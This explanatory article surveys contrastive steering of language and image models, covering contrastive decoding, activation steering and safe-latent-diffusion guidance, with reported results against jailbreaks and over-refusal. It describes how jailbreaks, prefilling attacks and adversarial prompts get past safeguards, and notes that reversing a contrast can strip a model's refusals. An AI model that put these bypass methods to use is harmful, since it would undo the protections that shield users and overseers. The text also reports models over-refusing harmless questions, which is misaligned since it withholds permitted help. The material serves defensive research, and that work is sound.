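# Contrastive steering of AI models at inference time: safety uses and side effects

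## What is contrastive steering at inference time?

Contrastive steering changes an AI model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its weights. An engineer compares two conditions that differ in one behaviour, such as a language model refusing a request and complying with it. The engineer measures the difference between the numbers the model computes in each condition, multiplies it by a chosen factor, and adds the result to the model's computation as it runs. In this example, a positive factor makes the model refuse more and a negative factor makes it refuse less. Researchers have used the technique to make chatbots refuse dangerous requests, to stop them refusing harmless ones, and to keep image generators from producing nudity and violence.

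### How a language model produces text

"Inference" means running a model, as opposed to training it. During training, developers show the model a vast number of examples and repeatedly adjust its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts connect. The main stage takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Shorter rounds of training, known as fine-tuning, then adapt the model to its intended use. At inference, the weights stay fixed while the model processes input text and produces output text.

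A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of four characters, or three-quarters of an English word, per token. The model converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Most current language models are transformers, which keep one running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the original token's vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts the vector's length at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

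Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. Unlike the model's weights, they depend on that input. Much of steering relies on an engineer being able to add an extra vector to the residual stream. Because each layer also adds its output to this stream, later layers process the extra vector just like the output of an earlier layer.

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

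p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains the full computation. For steering, it is enough to know that the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but adding 1 to a single token's logit multiplies its odds against each other token by about 2.7.

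### The common form

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, write the idea down in its simplest version. They run one model under two system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of a conversation. One prompt describes the behaviour they want and yields logits z⁺. The other describes the default or unwanted behaviour and yields z⁻. They choose the next token from

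z⁺ + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

where α is the steering strength. At α = 0 the model simply follows the wanted prompt.

Suppose the reply can begin with only two tokens, "Sorry" and "Sure". A cautious prompt gives them logits of 2 and 1, and a default prompt gives them 1 and 2. Under the cautious prompt alone, "Sorry" has a probability of 73%. The cautious logits minus the default logits are +1 for "Sorry" and −1 for "Sure". With α = 1, adding these differences to the cautious logits gives 3 and 0, which raises the probability of "Sorry" to 95%.

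Increasing the steering strength α also strengthens the intended behavior in real models, but it has a side effect. Dong and colleagues instructed Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to stick to one subject area and refuse everything else. It refused 18% of ordinary off-topic questions at α = 0, 61% at α = 1 and 81% at α = 2. Over the same range, its acceptance of questions it was supposed to answer fell from 99% to 73% and then to 44%. The paper describes this acceptance as stable or even rising, but in its results acceptance falls in all five models tested.

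Engineers apply the scaled difference in three places:

- Output scores, as above, where the method is called contrastive decoding. Example: subtract the logits a chatbot gives under a careless system prompt from those it gives under a careful one, and use the gap to favour cautious words.
- Image denoising. An image generator of the diffusion type starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, and safety guidance pushes those steps away from a described unsafe concept. Example: a user asks for a beach scene, and the system steers each step away from "nudity".
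- Activations, where the method is called activation steering. Example: add a "refusal" vector to the residual stream whenever the model reads a request.

The formula for images has the same form as the one for text. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (2025) gives the standard version as the noise prediction under the wanted description, plus a scaled difference between that prediction and the one under the unwanted description. In activation steering, by contrast, the engineer usually records the difference beforehand. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's activations over refusals of bad requests, subtracted the average over compliant answers, and stored the result as a steering vector v. At run time they replaced each activation h with h + αv.

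Recording a steering vector in advance saves a second run of the model, but the vector then points in the same direction whatever the user has typed. Contrastive decoding computes a new difference for every token. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared popular activation methods with ordinary written prompts and found a similar mismatch, in that a prompt strongly affects some tokens and hardly affects others.

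### Why not retrain, prompt or filter?

Developers cannot foresee every way a released model will misbehave. People keep finding new tricks for extracting harmful answers, and a model may need more caution once it gains web search or access to confidential documents. Retraining can deal with such problems, but Stickland and colleagues point out that it changes the model for every user, including the great majority whose requests were never a problem. They wanted a method that an operator could switch on for a suspicious request and leave off for others in the same batch. They say steering vectors make a model slightly more cautious but will not bring its compliance with dangerous requests close to zero.

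The alternatives differ in what they demand of whoever uses them.

| Method | Data | Access | Extra computation | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Examples of each new behaviour | Weights | A training run, then little or none | Restore the old weights |
| System prompt | None | Text input | A few more tokens to read | Delete the text |
| Input or output filter | Labelled examples, or a ready-made classifier | Text going in or out | A check on each message | Disconnect the filter |
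| Contrastive decoding | Two prompts | Logits | A second run of the model per token | Turn off the contrast |
| Safety guidance | A description of the unsafe concept | The denoising loop | An extra prediction per step | Turn off the guidance |
| Activation steering | Contrasting examples | Activations | One vector addition per steered layer | Set α to 0 |

Activation steering needs little data. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, built their vectors from 256 training examples. Steering also requires little computation, whereas a filter can be a sizeable model itself. When Stickland and colleagues placed a separate classifier in front of a chatbot with 7 billion weights, it roughly doubled the number of weights they had to hold in memory, though the proportional increase is smaller for a larger chatbot.

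Steering requires access to a model's activations. Customers who use a model through a company's interface normally don't have that access, so Goyal and Daumé consider prompting the most practical option for closed models. A company could steer its own model, but outside researchers mostly work with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models they steer are often small.

Steering has a numerical strength setting, whereas a developer writing a system prompt can only change the wording, for example from "be careful" to "be very careful". This is an advantage, but it does not make steering the better tool overall. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared activation steering, prompting and fine-tuning on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights. The models had to work a given concept into answers to ordinary questions. No activation method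 produced a stronger effect than the best prompting method tested without also producing larger side effects.

In their tests of the 2-billion-parameter model, prompting raised the presence of the concept by 0.96 and lowered the relevance of the answers by 0.11, both on scales from 0 to 2. The strongest activation method raised the concept by 1.31 but lowered relevance by 0.48. A plain difference of averages raised the concept by only 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27. These were mostly everyday concepts rather than safety behaviours, so the ranking may not carry over to refusal. Even so, prompting is a fair standard of comparison, and anyone proposing to steer a model should try it first.

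### Refusals and attacks

A refusal is a reply that declines a request. Over-refusal occurs when a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Goyal and Daumé give the example of someone who wants to make a realistic prop knife for a play. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse.

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful result. This rate depends heavily on how the tester counts successes, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes two versions. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 harmful goals and succeeds exactly once per goal. The rate is 10% when averaged over attempts, but 100% if one success is enough to count a goal as achieved. The second number is closer to what a patient attacker experiences.

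Testers also disagree over what counts as a success. A reply without a refusal may still be useless to a criminal, so *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends stating the success criterion along with the attacker's resources. In its experiments, changing the budgets of two attacks reversed their ranking. Some models also give harmful answers to plain requests, so the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports each attack's success rate alongside the rate of unsafe responses without any attack. If the rates are 30% with the attack and 25% without it, the attack has added little.

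The choice of attack can affect the results more than any other factor. Stickland and colleagues reported that hand-written jailbreaks succeeded about 20% of the time against Llama-2-chat-7B. Against the same model, an attack that writes the opening words of the harmful answer and lets the model continue succeeded about 90% of the time.

Both attacks existed before the defence they were used to test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence, or feedback from it, to design or adjust the attack. A low success rate for a fixed list of old jailbreaks is weak evidence that the defence would stop an attacker who can probe it and try again.

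### Checking for damage

Researchers who steer a model usually want to know whether it can still write, recall facts and do sums. Three measures recur.

Perplexity is a proxy for fluency that measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. Garbled text scores high, but fluent text that ignores the question can score low, as can a phrase repeated over and over.

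MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. A model may keep picking the right letter after its longer answers have gotten worse. Stickland and colleagues preferred MT-Bench as a more realistic test of an assistant. It has 80 multi-turn questions with open-ended answers, which another model grades.

GSM8K consists of school-level arithmetic word problems that the model works through in writing. It tests a narrow range of reasoning, and its scores depend on following the required format as well as on arithmetic. In Goyal and Daumé's tests, Gemma-2-2B scored zero before any steering, mainly because it did not format its answers as the scoring required. Since the score could not fall any further, the test could not have detected damage from steering on that model.

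None of these measures tests safety, so a developer who relies on them alone can miss a loss of safety. Goyal and Daumé steered Llama-3.1-8B to reduce over-refusal. One of their methods left the MMLU score unchanged and raised the GSM8K score by two points, but the model's safety score on harmful requests with a jailbreak attached fell from 0.55 to 0.25.

### What to ask of a steering method

Four questions cover most of what a developer needs to know before relying on a tool like this:

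1. Does it change the target behaviour? The answer can differ between models and between methods, so a result on one small model is only a starting point.
2. What else does it change? Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, use the word entanglement for unintended shifts in other behaviours. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, looked for them across 67 behaviours in three open-weight models and found them common and often lopsided: steering one behaviour may shift another without the reverse being true.
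3. Does it hold under attack? The attackers should include some who know about the steering and can adjust to it.
4. What remains when someone switches it off? Steering leaves the weights alone, so removing it brings back the original model with whatever harmful behaviour it had. With an open-weight model, anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the steering.

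## How does contrasting output probabilities make text safer?

Contrastive decoding makes a refusal more likely by changing the scores from which a model picks its next token. The first versions needed several models. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) designed *DExperts* to stop a language model from producing toxic text without retraining it. They trained small "expert" models on desirable text and "anti-expert" models on undesirable text, then combined their outputs with those of the main model. A token got a high probability only if it was likely under the experts and unlikely under the anti-experts. The method needs only the main model's output probabilities, so small experts could steer a much larger model, including GPT-3.

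Li, Holtzman and colleagues named the technique in *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), where they used it to improve writing quality rather than safety. They ran a large "expert" model beside a small "amateur" one and scored each token by log p(expert) − log p(amateur). Small models produce repetitive or incoherent text more often than large ones, so subtracting the amateur's log probabilities removes some of those faults.

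Safety researchers replaced the large and small models with a cautious condition and a careless one. The general rule is Dong and colleagues' formula with the terms rearranged:

score = (1 + α)z⁺ − αz⁻

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are again a token's logits under the favoured and unwanted conditions. Other papers use different forms of the rule, so the same α can steer the model more strongly in one paper than in another.

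### An example with three tokens

In this example, a model is about to answer a harmful request and can choose from only three tokens: "Sorry", "Sure" and a nonsense token. The numbers are invented, and α is 0.5.

| Token | z⁺ | z⁻ | Probability under z⁺ | Score | Probability after the contrast | Probability with the nonsense removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 1.0 | −1.0 | 38% | 2.0 | 58% | 73% |
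| "Sure" | 1.5 | 2.5 | 62% | 1.0 | 21% | 27% |
| Nonsense | −4 | −14 | 0.25% | 1.0 | 21% | – |

The first two rows show the same benefit as the earlier two-token example: the contrast makes "Sorry" the likeliest opening.

The rule can also make text less fluent by raising the score of a nonsense token. The one in this example is very unlikely under both conditions, but its two logits differ by ten points, so the rule adds half of that, five points, to its score. One reply in five would now begin with this token. A real vocabulary contains thousands of tokens that make no sense at any given point, and the software repeats the calculation for every token it steers, so the risk grows with the length of the answer.

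*Contrastive Decoding* already included a remedy, which is to discard implausible tokens before applying the contrast. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) spells out the test. A token stays in the running only if

p⁺(token) ≥ β × (the highest p⁺ of any token)

where p⁺ is the probability under the favoured condition and β is a fraction that the engineer picks. With β = 0.1, the bar in the example is a tenth of 62%, or about 6%. The nonsense token falls far below it, and "Sorry" rises to 73%.

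This cut-off has a drawback for safety work. If a jailbreak lowered the probability of "Sorry" to 3% under the favoured condition while "Sure" stood at 90%, the same β would remove the refusal, and even a very strong contrast could not restore it.

In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that a formula with no cut-off can severely reduce response quality. They steered every token of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct away from an uncensored version of the same model running under an unsafe system prompt. At full strength, the share of harmful responses fell from 12.3% to 6.6%, but on responses that had needed no steering, the quality score from a judging model fell from 64.5 to almost zero. Their formula is z⁺ − αz⁻, so full strength (α = 1) leaves only the difference between the two conditions, which is the original expert-minus-amateur score without the filter that made it usable.

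### A safety-tuned copy

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *SafeDecoding* that when they jailbroke Vicuna-7B, "Sure" dominated the candidates for the first token, but "Sorry", "I" and "As" were still among them. The model could still refuse if those tokens became more likely.

They tipped it with a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to refuse. They took 36 harmful requests from 18 categories, sampled the model's own answers to them, and kept those that GPT-4 recognised as refusals. Fine-tuning on these answers, 72 at most, took less than a minute per model. At run time, the original and the copy both read the user's request. The software goes down each model's list of likeliest tokens until the two lists share at least five, and it discards all the others. It then scores the shared tokens by

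p(original) + 3 × (p(copy) − p(original))

which is the general rule with α = 2, except that it mixes probabilities rather than logits. After two tokens the copy drops out, and the original model writes the rest of the answer alone.

Xu and colleagues tested five open-weight models, each with about 7 billion weights, against six jailbreaks. GCG uses the model's gradients to find a string of characters that gets the model to give a harmful answer. AutoDAN generates prompts with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request until it works. The other three use ready-made prompts. The table gives attack success rates before and after the defence for three of the models.

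| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-chat-7B | Dolphin-Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% → 4% | 32% → 0% | 96% → 24% |
| AutoDAN | 88% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 98% → 40% |
| PAIR | 88% → 4% | 18% → 4% | 82% → 64% |
| DeepInception | 100% → 0% | 10% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| SAP30 | 83% → 9% | 0% → 0% | 89% → 65% |
| Online templates | 40% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 89% → 44% |

Vicuna gained the most, while Llama-2 was already hard to jailbreak with these prompts. The defence probably did much less for Dolphin because Dolphin is an "uncensored" model with little tendency to refuse. The contrast raises the probability of a refusal that is already among the likely tokens, and Dolphin's likely tokens may not have included one. Dolphin's results with the defence against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR may also look better than they should, because the researchers had generated those prompts against Llama-2.

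The side effects on ordinary tasks were small. Vicuna's MT-Bench score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and Llama-2's from 6.38 to 6.07. Generation took 7% longer per token on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama-2. The safety-tuned copy would have been a poor assistant by itself. The Vicuna copy scored only 3.46 on MT-Bench because it refused harmless requests too, and the PAIR attack still succeeded against it 18% of the time.

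These success rates can understate how often attacks work, because Xu and colleagues counted an attack as a failure whenever the response contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". This misses answers that refuse first and then comply, and they found 31 of those among 250 responses. DeepInception's success rate against Guanaco-7B, another of the five models, fell from 100% to 2%, but GPT-4 still rated the average harmfulness of the answers at 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.34 before.

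MT-Bench is also a poor measure of over-refusal, since few of its questions sound dangerous. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, tested Llama-2-chat-7B on XSTest, a collection of questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. SafeDecoding raised false refusals from 20% to 28% according to a judging model, and from 27% to 66% according to a search for refusal phrases. The most likely reason for the gap is that many answers opened with an apology and then helped anyway, which is much better than refusing but still an odd way to answer a harmless question.

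### Opposite prompts

A second model takes up memory and needs training. In *ROSE Doesn't Do That* (2024), Zhong, Ding and colleagues avoided both by running a single model under a good system prompt and a reversed one, then subtracting the second set of outputs from the first. They tested the method on models with 7 to 20 billion weights. However, the model has to process each query twice, and the result depends on how well the reversed prompt is worded.

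*Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses an optimiser to adjust two prompts, one that starts as an ordinary safety prompt and one that starts as its opposite. The prompts are "soft", meaning that they consist of vectors used in place of a system prompt's words, and these vectors need not match any real words.

To train the "safeguarding" and "adversarial" prompts, the researchers had ChatGPT write 100 safe and 100 unsafe instructions. An uncensored Llama-2 answered each one under three prompts, which gave 600 examples. The optimiser adjusts the safeguarding prompt to make refusals of unsafe instructions more likely and compliant answers less likely, and adjusts the adversarial prompt to do the opposite. An extra term in both objectives preserves normal answers to safe instructions. The process takes less than three minutes per model and doesn't change the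 model's weights.

At run time, each token's score is z(safeguarding) − 0.5 × z(adversarial). This ranks tokens in the same order as the general rule with α = 1, and Zhao and colleagues always chose the top-ranked token.

The tests covered seven models with 7 to 13 billion weights and used five sets of 100 harmful requests, with ChatGPT judging the responses. With an ordinary safety prompt, 28.6% of responses were harmful on average. Subtracting a hand-written opposite prompt cut this to 15.6%, more than half of the improvement achieved by the optimised pair of prompts, which cut it to 7.6%. Optimisation helped most on weakly trained models such as Bloom-7B, where harmful responses fell from 58% to 44% with hand-written prompts and to 24% with optimised ones. On Vicuna-13B, about 3% of responses were harmful with either version.

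Subtracting the output probabilities of a bad condition does little good unless the favoured condition already leans towards refusing. In one test, an uncensored Llama-2-7B with both a safeguarding and an adversarial soft prompt gave harmless answers to 96% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. Subtracting the model's unprompted output instead of its adversarially prompted output lowered the figure only to 92%, but removing the safeguarding prompt and keeping the adversarial one lowered it to 18%.

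Zhao and colleagues tested the defence on Mistral-7B-Instruct with two jailbreaks. They told the model to play an amoral chatbot called AIM in one, and forbade it to use words such as "cannot" and "unable" in the other. They counted only requests that the model had handled safely before the jailbreak. The defence cut AIM's success rate from 78% to 23% and the word ban's from 41% to 2%. These are easy tests, because both prompts were already public and neither had been adapted to the defence.

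In a helpfulness test on 100 everyday instructions, the two uncensored Llamas beat an older OpenAI model about as often as before, but Guanaco-7B's win rate fell from 92% to 85%. The researchers also found that safety rises with α at first and then declines, because a strong contrast suppresses sensible tokens too. They report no running times, though the method processes two inputs for every token.

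Another option is to train a harmful model to serve as the unwanted condition. *SAFEINFER* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) trained one on about 100 harmful questions and answers, and combined the subtraction with an activation vector added at the ninth layer of the protected model. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions, unsafe answers from Llama-2-chat-7B fell from 49% to 4%. The activation vector alone lowered the rate to 24% and the subtraction alone lowered it to 5%, so most of the reduction came from the subtraction. Mistral-7B improved less, from 59% to 35%.

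Llama-2's over-refusal rate on XSTest rose only from 18% to 20%. On the same test, Banerjee and colleagues measured 80% for SafeDecoding, while Wang and colleagues got 28% from their judge. Starting rates also differ widely between papers. For HEx-PHI requests against an undefended Llama-2-chat-7B, Xu and colleagues recorded a 2% success rate and Banerjee and colleagues recorded 49%. One team searched for refusal phrases, and the other asked GPT-4 whether the answer raised ethical concerns. Comparing methods makes sense within one of these papers, but not across them.

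### Turning the contrast against over-refusal

The same arithmetic can make a model refuse less. In *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" They found that models gave the word "kill" about as much attention in a harmless sentence as in a harmful one, and that a system prompt stressing safety made this worse.

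Self-CD runs the model with and without the safety prompt, treats the difference as excess caution, and subtracts it. In the general rule, the run without the safety prompt is the favoured condition and the run with it is the unwanted one. Self-CD's recommended strength of 2.5 corresponds to α = 1.5. Anyone who controls the decoding software can use the same method to remove the model's refusals of dangerous requests.

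On the harmless questions in XSTest, Llama-2-chat-7B refused 54% with its safety prompt and 10% with Self-CD. Deleting the safety prompt accounts for part of that drop, since this alone lowered refusals to 38%. On Mistral-7B, deleting the prompt lowered refusals from 45% to 4%, and Self-CD lowered them to zero. Self-CD is therefore worth the extra computation only on models that over-refuse even without a safety prompt.

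Shi and colleagues compared four models' answers to hazardous questions and judged the effect on safety to be negligible. But when Qi, Lyu and colleagues later applied Self-CD to Llama-3-8B in *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026), refusals of plainly malicious requests dropped from 99% to 92%. Averaged over three models, the general quality of answers fell from 4.43 to 3.88 on a five-point scale, with the largest loss in depth. Generation took about twice as long.

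### Why the first few tokens matter

SafeDecoding adds only a few per cent to the running time because it steers just the first two tokens. This can be enough because a language model writes each token as a continuation of everything before it. A reply that starts "I'm sorry, but I cannot" will most likely continue as a refusal, while one that starts "Sure, here is" will most likely give the answer. Many jailbreaks work by making the model start its reply agreeably, so a defence that makes it start with a refusal can block them. Steering only two tokens also protects fluency, since the contrast can introduce at most two bad tokens.

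Safety then depends on the opening words of the response, while the model can still write the rest of the harmful answer. Researchers call this shallow safety alignment. In a prefilling attack, the attacker exploits this weakness directly by writing the opening words of the harmful answer.

Wang and colleagues prefilled ten tokens of a harmful answer and measured how often the model continued it. Llama-2-chat-7B did so 33.0% of the time with no defence and 33.9% with SafeDecoding, and Vicuna-7B did so 68% and 65% of the time. SafeDecoding still steers two tokens, but they fall in the middle of a harmful sentence. Its safety-tuned copy of the model has only learned to refuse at the start of an answer, so it probably continues the sentence much as the original does, leaving almost no difference between their output probabilities to amplify.

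Wang and colleagues' own method, Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, keeps steering throughout the answer. It uses a much smaller expert, TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, which they trained to break off even after a harmful beginning. The small model drafts three tokens at a time and the large model checks all three at once, which is faster than having the large model write them one by one. The software also tracks how many drafted tokens survive the check:

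- When most survive, the two models agree and the request is probably harmless. The software chooses among tokens that both models rate highly, and falls back on the large model's list if the shared tokens leave out its favourites.
- When few survive, the small model is probably trying to refuse. The software then accepts candidates from either model's list, so a refusal can win even if the large model rates it as very unlikely. This avoids the problem of a cut-off that removes the refusal.

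With ten prefilled tokens, the attack's success rate fell to 3.6% on Llama-2-chat-7B and 11% on Vicuna. With forty, it was 9.7% on Llama-2, so the defence weakens as the attacker prefills more tokens. On the newer Llama-3.1-8B, with a 1-billion-weight expert from the same family, the success rate of ten-token prefilling fell from 47% to 2.5%. The model's GSM8K score dropped from 82% to 75%, whereas fine-tuning the large model for the same property cut the score to 10%. On the Llama-2 and Vicuna models, generation took 0.71 to 0.92 times as long as normal.

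With the Llama-2 settings, the formula's cautious mode comes to 80% of the small model's probability plus 20% of the large model's. Unexpectedly, this is a weighted average of the two models, with nothing subtracted. Having a well-trained expert seems to matter more here than exaggerating the difference between models.

The method also reproduces its expert's faults. Wang and colleagues found that it hardly increased refusals of harmless questions on Llama-2-chat-7B. When Qi and colleagues reran the method, these refusals rose from 33% to 72% on Llama-3-8B but changed little on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

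### Deciding when to steer

Qi and colleagues' method, AdaCD, chooses for each token whether to steer towards refusal, as SafeDecoding always does, or away from it, as Self-CD always does. It runs the model once normally and once under the system prompt "Please refuse to answer me!", and compares the two runs to find the tokens that express refusal. If the top token under this prompt is also the model's normal first choice, and the model is about as confident in it, AdaCD makes refusal tokens more likely. Otherwise it makes them less likely. The reasoning is that a model will lean towards refusing a truly malicious request with or without the prompt. AdaCD steers only the first few tokens of the response, and it discards any candidate token whose probability is below a hundredth of the top candidate's.

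Across Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, refusals of harmless questions fell from 30% to 19% on average, while refusals of malicious requests stayed at about 99.5%. Generation took 2% to 5% longer.

This rule could make a model less safe after a successful jailbreak. If the attack has made "Sure" the model's normal first choice, the two runs differ, and AdaCD makes a refusal even less likely, as it would for a harmless question. Qi and colleagues tested malicious requests that the models already refused almost every time, so their results don't show whether this happens.

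Hu and colleagues used a separate guard model to decide when to apply the contrast. The system withholds the latest 40 tokens from the user, and the guard checks the text every 20 tokens. If the guard flags something, the system deletes the withheld tokens and regenerates them with the contrast switched on, up to five times. Because the checks continue throughout the answer, they can also catch harm that appears late. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, full-strength contrast with this system left 4.6% of responses harmful, and the answers beat GPT-4o's in 50% of comparisons. Applying full-strength contrast to every token had left 6.6% harmful, and the answers won almost no comparisons.

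They also tried replacing the contrast by asking the model to criticise what it had just written, then letting it continue from the criticism. Harmful responses stayed at 4.5% and the win rate rose to 56%. On this model at least, most of the benefit came from knowing when to intervene, and contrastive decoding was not the best way to intervene.

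## How does guidance keep image generators from unsafe content?

Safety guidance applies the same kind of contrast to images. It acts on the whole image at every step, whereas contrastive decoding handles one token at a time.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to captioned images and teaching a neural network to predict that noise. To generate an image, the software starts from pure noise, and the network uses the user's prompt to predict the noise to remove. The software subtracts a little of the predicted noise and repeats the process with the result. After about 50 rounds, a clean image remains.

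Nearly all the experiments below used Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight models, mostly the early version 1.4. These models denoise a compressed version of the image, called the latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. The early denoising steps set the composition, and the later ones fill in detail.

### Classifier-free guidance

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the usual way to make an image follow its description more closely. During training they withheld the description at random, so that one network learned to predict noise both with and without it. At each generation step, the software computes both predictions and combines them:

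(1 + w)ε(p) − wε(∅) = ε(p) + w(ε(p) − ε(∅))

Here ε(p) is the predicted noise under prompt p, ε(∅) is the prediction with no prompt, and w is the guidance strength. This is the general rule for contrastive decoding with α = w, where the prompted prediction is the favoured condition and the unprompted one is the unwanted condition. A higher w improves individual images but reduces the variety among them.

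Later papers usually write the same formula as ε(∅) + s(ε(p) − ε(∅)), where s = 1 + w. The simplest safety measure, a negative prompt, replaces ε(∅) with ε(S), the model's prediction when given a description of unsafe content. If S is "nudity", the software steers away from nudity at every step, even when the user's prompt is unrelated to it.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023) aimed to correct only the images that needed it. They kept the two predictions of classifier-free guidance and added a third, ε(S), based on a description of unsafe content. This description was a list of 20 terms, including "violence", "nudity" and "drug use".

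The user's prompt changes the unprompted prediction by ε(p) − ε(∅), and the unsafe description changes it by ε(S) − ε(∅). Safe Latent Diffusion subtracts a scaled version of the second change from the first:

ε(∅) + s[ε(p) − ε(∅) − μ(ε(S) − ε(∅))]

The multiplier μ has a separate value for each number in the latent:

- If ε(p) − ε(S) is below a threshold λ, μ = min(1, g × |ε(p) − ε(S)|), where g is the safety scale.
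- Otherwise μ = 0, and the software applies ordinary guidance.

(The published formula has max where this one has min, but the accompanying text describes a cap.)

In an example with invented values for one number in the latent, ε(∅) is 0.10, ε(p) is 0.30, ε(S) is 0.32 and s is 7.5. Ordinary guidance gives 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.20 = 1.60. The difference ε(p) − ε(S) = −0.02 is below the threshold λ = 0.01, and with g = 1,000, μ reaches its cap of 1. The result is 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.20 − 0.22) = −0.05, so the correction cancels the prompt's effect on this number. If ε(S) were 0.15 instead, the difference would exceed the threshold and the result would stay at 1.60.

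Two other settings affect the timing of the corrections. A warm-up period leaves the first few steps uncorrected so that the composition can form. A momentum term carries over part of the earlier corrections, which strengthens the correction to any part of the latent that repeatedly needs it.

The researchers tested four strength settings on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that real users had written for Stable Diffusion. The prompts were chosen because they were likely to produce inappropriate images in seven categories, such as violence, self-harm and sexual content. Only 1.5% of the prompts were toxic in their wording, so a filter for bad words would have missed nearly all of them. Two image classifiers judged ten images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated for each prompt. The table also gives FID, a statistical distance between generated images and a reference set (lower is better), measured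 on ordinary captions.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale g | Threshold λ | Inappropriate images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety guidance | – | – | – | 39% | 14.4 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% | 15.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.9 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.3 |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 9% | 18.8 |

A plain negative prompt left 18% of images inappropriate, about the same as the medium setting. The Max setting left 9%, which is roughly the classifiers' false alarm rate, so few of those images may actually have been inappropriate. For prompts that led to nudity, the medium setting tended to add a bikini, and the stronger settings tended to add something more like a dress.

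Guidance hardly changed how well images matched their prompts, as measured by the CLIP model. In a user study, people rated the guided image as equal or better about 63% of the time for quality and 60% for matching the prompt, so they preferred the unguided image in nearly 40% of comparisons. Schramowski and colleagues concluded that guidance did not harm quality, although FID got worse at every setting.

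Schramowski and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual images out of the training data. It still produced inappropriate images for 29% of the sexual prompts, compared with 35% for version 1.4 without guidance and 6% for version 1.4 with guidance at its Max setting. Guidance can only steer away from a concept that the model has learned, so they advised against removing all such images from training data. They also warned that someone could reverse the sign of the correction to produce mostly inappropriate images.

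### Too strong and too weak at once

The I2P prompts came from users who were not trying to defeat a safeguard. In *SP-Guard*, Yu and Moon (2025) tested Safe Latent Diffusion on adversarial prompts, which are designed to get past safeguards. On the Ring-A-Bell collection, the share of unsafe images fell from 79% without guidance to 75% at the weak setting and 34% at Max. Image quality on harmless captions worsened over the same range, with FID rising from 19.4 to 20.7 and then to 33.9.

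Yu and Moon traced the failure to the multiplier μ. Its cap limits the correction no matter how unsafe the prompt is. The threshold also applies the correction in the wrong places, because it lets through any number where ε(p) is far below ε(S), even though the two predictions disagree. At Max, the threshold is so loose that the correction spreads over most of the picture. It can then change the background and leave an image that is different but equally unsafe.

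A negative prompt of fixed strength has a similar problem. The difference ε(S) − ε(∅) is not zero even for a harmless picture, such as one of a teapot, so subtracting it changes the picture. *Concept Removal Guidance* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off, in which a high strength causes visual artefacts and drift from the prompt, while a low one fails against adversarial prompts.

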